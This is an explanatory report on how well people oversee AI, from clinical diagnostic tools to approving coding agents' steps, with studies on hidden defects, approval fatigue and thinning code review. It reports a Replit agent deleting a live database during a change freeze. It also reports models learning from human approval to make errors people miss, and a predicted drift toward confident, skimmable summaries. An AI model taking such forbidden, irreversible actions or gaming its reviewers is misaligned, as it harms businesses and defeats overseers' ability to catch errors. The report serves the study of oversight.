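Full review works best if the reviewer can check an output quickly. In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, software that pointed out possible growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctor could look at the spot on the screen and decide within moments. In Goh's trial, the model gave a whole diagnosis. Checking a diagnosis, like checking a machine's ECG reading, takes nearly as much work as reaching one unaided. Sánchez suggests this difference explains why AI helped in the colonoscopy trial but not in Goh's, but neither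 trial tested that explanation.

Like bias, a failure that affects a whole hospital is hard to notice by looking at one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Researchers compared its alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to find such faults, because they can monitor results across many patients.

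## From 2025: people approving the work of AI agents

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little instruction along the way. The person who checks its work has to judge a long chain of actions, whereas a doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis has one answer to judge. Most of the evidence comes from software development, where people use agents most.

Suppose the bank asks an agent to update its payslip reader for a new layout. The agent searches the code, edits several files, runs tests, reads the error messages and edits the files again. One of the bank's engineers could approve each step before the agent takes it. This would let her prevent a harmful action, but a single step is often hard to judge on its own. For example, whether the agent was right to delete a line may depend on what it writes ten steps later.

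She could instead review the finished work. Programmers usually do this with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can discuss before anyone merges it into the shared code. She can then see how the changes fit together, but it's too late to prevent anything the agent did elsewhere. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a business's live database during a freeze on changes, and the business's founder found out only afterwards.

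Or she could watch the agent and stop it if it goes wrong. She would interrupt it less often, but she would need the sustained attention that Bainbridge thought people could not give. Agents also produce text faster than anyone can read.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 incidents, including the Replit case, into 12 kinds of failure. The paper notes that people who set up agents often have to choose between approving every step and seeing only the result. All 12 occurred both when people took part in each decision and when the agent led, so closer supervision did not rule out any of them. But when the agent led, the incidents included harm to people who had never used it and actions that nobody could undo. The incidents come from public databases of reported failures, which can't show how often agents fail under each level of supervision.

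### Small error rates over many steps

Even an agent that rarely makes a mistake can be unreliable over a long task. If each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through n steps without an error is pⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

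If an agent gets 99% of steps right, about four in ten 50-step tasks contain at least one error. A reviewer who judges single steps sees 99 right ones for every wrong one, so by the break-even condition she improves on the machine only if she is more than 99 times as likely to change a wrong step as a right one. A reviewer who judges finished tasks sees about 1.5 good ones for every faulty one, so she only has to be just over 1.5 times as likely to change a faulty task as a good one.

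That makes reviewing finished work look much easier than it is, because she has to find one bad step among 50. The condition is also too strict for step approval. If she refuses a good step, the agent can usually ask again or try another way, so her mistake may only cause a delay.

The steps of a real task depend on one another. An agent that misunderstands the request at the start may get many later steps wrong, which concentrates the errors in fewer tasks. It may also run a test, notice a mistake and fix it. With both effects, more than 61% of tasks end up correct for the same average success rate per step. But errors still add up over a long task, and people can help only if they can find the errors.

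### Hidden defects in an agent's code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people find such errors. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each used a coding agent to write six small functions. Two of the agent's functions were correct, two had an obvious defect that made them fail the automatic checks, and two had a hidden defect but passed. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

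Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got in each task:

| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Hidden defect present | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages.)

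Participants most often missed defects because their checks were too general. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total each member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could rerun the example that came with the task, or ask the agent to check its own work, without learning anything about refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the total should have been zero. Nine of 12 people solved this task, but only one of 12 solved another, in which the code wrongly merged two classes when one began at the moment the other ended.

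Participants did some extra checking in about 92% of tasks in both halves of the experiment, but they fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half and 51% in the second. Between the halves, they saw how their first three solutions had done. Afterwards they checked no more often but recognised more of the defects, so an employer who only counted checks would have missed the improvement.

Typing speed and mouse movements did not distinguish success from failure either. People who fixed the defect spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes on average compared with 5.8 for those who didn't, and they spent a larger share of that time not typing. They may have been reading or thinking, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair.

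Confidence was no better a guide. In 79% of the tasks where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings. Comparing two people's ratings would not have shown which of them checked more carefully.

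An obvious failure seemed to make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from just six people.

The tasks were short, the researchers planted the defects, and nobody's business depended on the code. Some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But a third of the tasks had a hidden defect and participants got feedback halfway through, and both probably made them more suspicious than they would be at work. The 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

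### What an approval rate can show

Far more data exist on how often people approve an agent's steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. About 62% of users have at some point turned permission checks off or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

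An approval rate of 97% could mean that the agent nearly always asks to do something sensible, or that people click without reading. In the terms of the break-even condition, where a is the share of requests that are fine, the share that people refuse is

(1 − a)d + af

The first part counts the bad requests they stop and the second the good ones they refuse. Very different reviewers can arrive at the same 3%:

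| Reviewer | Bad requests per 1,000 | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Catches some | 100 | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses at random | 30 | About 1 | About 29 | 97% |

To tell these reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were bad. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work, which suggests that they pay more attention to plans than to single commands. But users may reject a sound plan because they changed their minds or prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure errors either.

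Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command had no effect. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a separate program checks each action and blocks risky ones, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

The testers refused only 6 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding a person to auto mode would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point, but it would have interrupted that person for every command.

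These are a company's own results about a product it wanted customers to adopt. The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and might have been more careful with their employer's database. The post also gives auto mode's d but not its f, which is how often it blocked safe commands. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that were meant to look dangerous. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026, but still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

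An earlier Anthropic study looked at how users change with experience. New users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40% of sessions, and that they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

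So experienced users seem to move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. They may have learned where it needs help. But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that they catch more errors, because someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one and has less need to interrupt.

### The argument that oversight weakens the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of agents makes inattentive approval likely. Users have to authorise actions, check facts, follow the plan and foresee harm while trying to get their own work done. The agent produces more material than they can read, spread over logs, tool calls and files. After enough approval requests, they stop paying close attention, which the paper calls approval fatigue.

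Using the agent also gives her less practice at the work she is supposed to judge. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to AI agents, which Mitchell and colleagues sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". They also warn that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. People would then approve work even less carefully.

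The evidence is strongest for fatigue. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Tiredness is a natural explanation, though people who got through that many requests may also have clicked faster from the start.

Loss of skill is harder to establish. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into older automation and other uses of AI, such as a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. In the hidden-defect experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people who often delegated work to agents did no better or worse than those who seldom did. The experiment covered only 36 people at a single point in time, so it can't rule out a slow decline. The training loop is a prediction, although Wen and colleagues' small models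 did learn from human approval to make errors that people were less likely to notice.

#### Proposed remedies

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Some make the reviewer think before she approves, for example by recording her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, or by answering a question such as what evidence would change her mind. In Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, however, judging first did not protect people from a failing system. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike designs that reduce over-reliance.

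Other remedies save her attention for decisions that need it. The agent could take routine steps within fixed limits, ask only about consequential ones and present related changes together. Automatic checks could handle whatever needs no judgement. Anthropic's comparison supports using automatic checks, at least for dangerous commands, but in the experiment with hidden defects the automatic checks had passed.

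An employer can also watch for signs that reviews are getting worse, such as review times that stay the same while the work gets more complex. Or it can plant known errors and count how many of them reviewers find. This measures d directly, unlike approval rates. But Bainbridge thought that artificial failures would make operators distrust the computer, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes.

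The remaining proposals concern the job itself, including breaks, rotation, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving the work. Breaks seem sensible because refusals dropped over a session, but Anthropic didn't test whether a break restores attention. The paper has no experiment of its own, so its proposals are mainly ideas to try.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it goes. The hidden-defect experiment gives the objection some support, since people did much better after they saw how they had done. At work, though, people can't learn this way from defects that nobody notices.

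### Twice as much code to review

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the size of its effect is uncertain. The paper's main estimate is a 46% increase.

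The total number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. AI reviewers took over much of the checking:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

In both periods, human reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without a comment. While the total number of pull requests tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

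Reverts, which undo a change after someone has merged it, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests afterwards than before. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. In the two weeks after one of their AI-written changes was merged, developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. If people had been catching many serious errors, one might expect more problems afterwards.

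These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show how many errors the human reviewers caught, before or after. Human review may never have caught many errors that would lead to a revert, the AI reviewers may have caught them instead, or the AI-written code may have had fewer of them to begin with. Some defects may also still be in the code, since He and colleagues had no records of defects or outages. The merge rate is ambiguous too, because a pull request could go unmerged because a reviewer caught an error or because its author dropped an experiment.

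Human review has also thinned at other companies. Across 224 organisations, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of about 8 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted work and to 46% for other code. The fall in both suggests that reviewers are stretched across all their work.

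But people sometimes review agents' work closely. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those from humans, even though people merged agents' work faster. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

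OpenAI's figures cover human intervention at an earlier stage, while the agent is still working. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had a system that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

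The company used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an unclear outcome. It takes the result to mean that agents still need a good deal of steering. A researcher may step in to correct a mistake, but also to answer a question, supply a missing file or ask for something different. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it can't show how many would have failed without intervention. If researchers intervened just as often in failed tasks, their help may have made less difference than it seems.

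Even so, the figure is evidence that people still have something to add once an agent starts work. An engineer who tells an agent halfway through a task that it has misread a payslip layout prevents a faulty pull request. Her correction would not appear in the merge and revert rates that He and colleagues measured.
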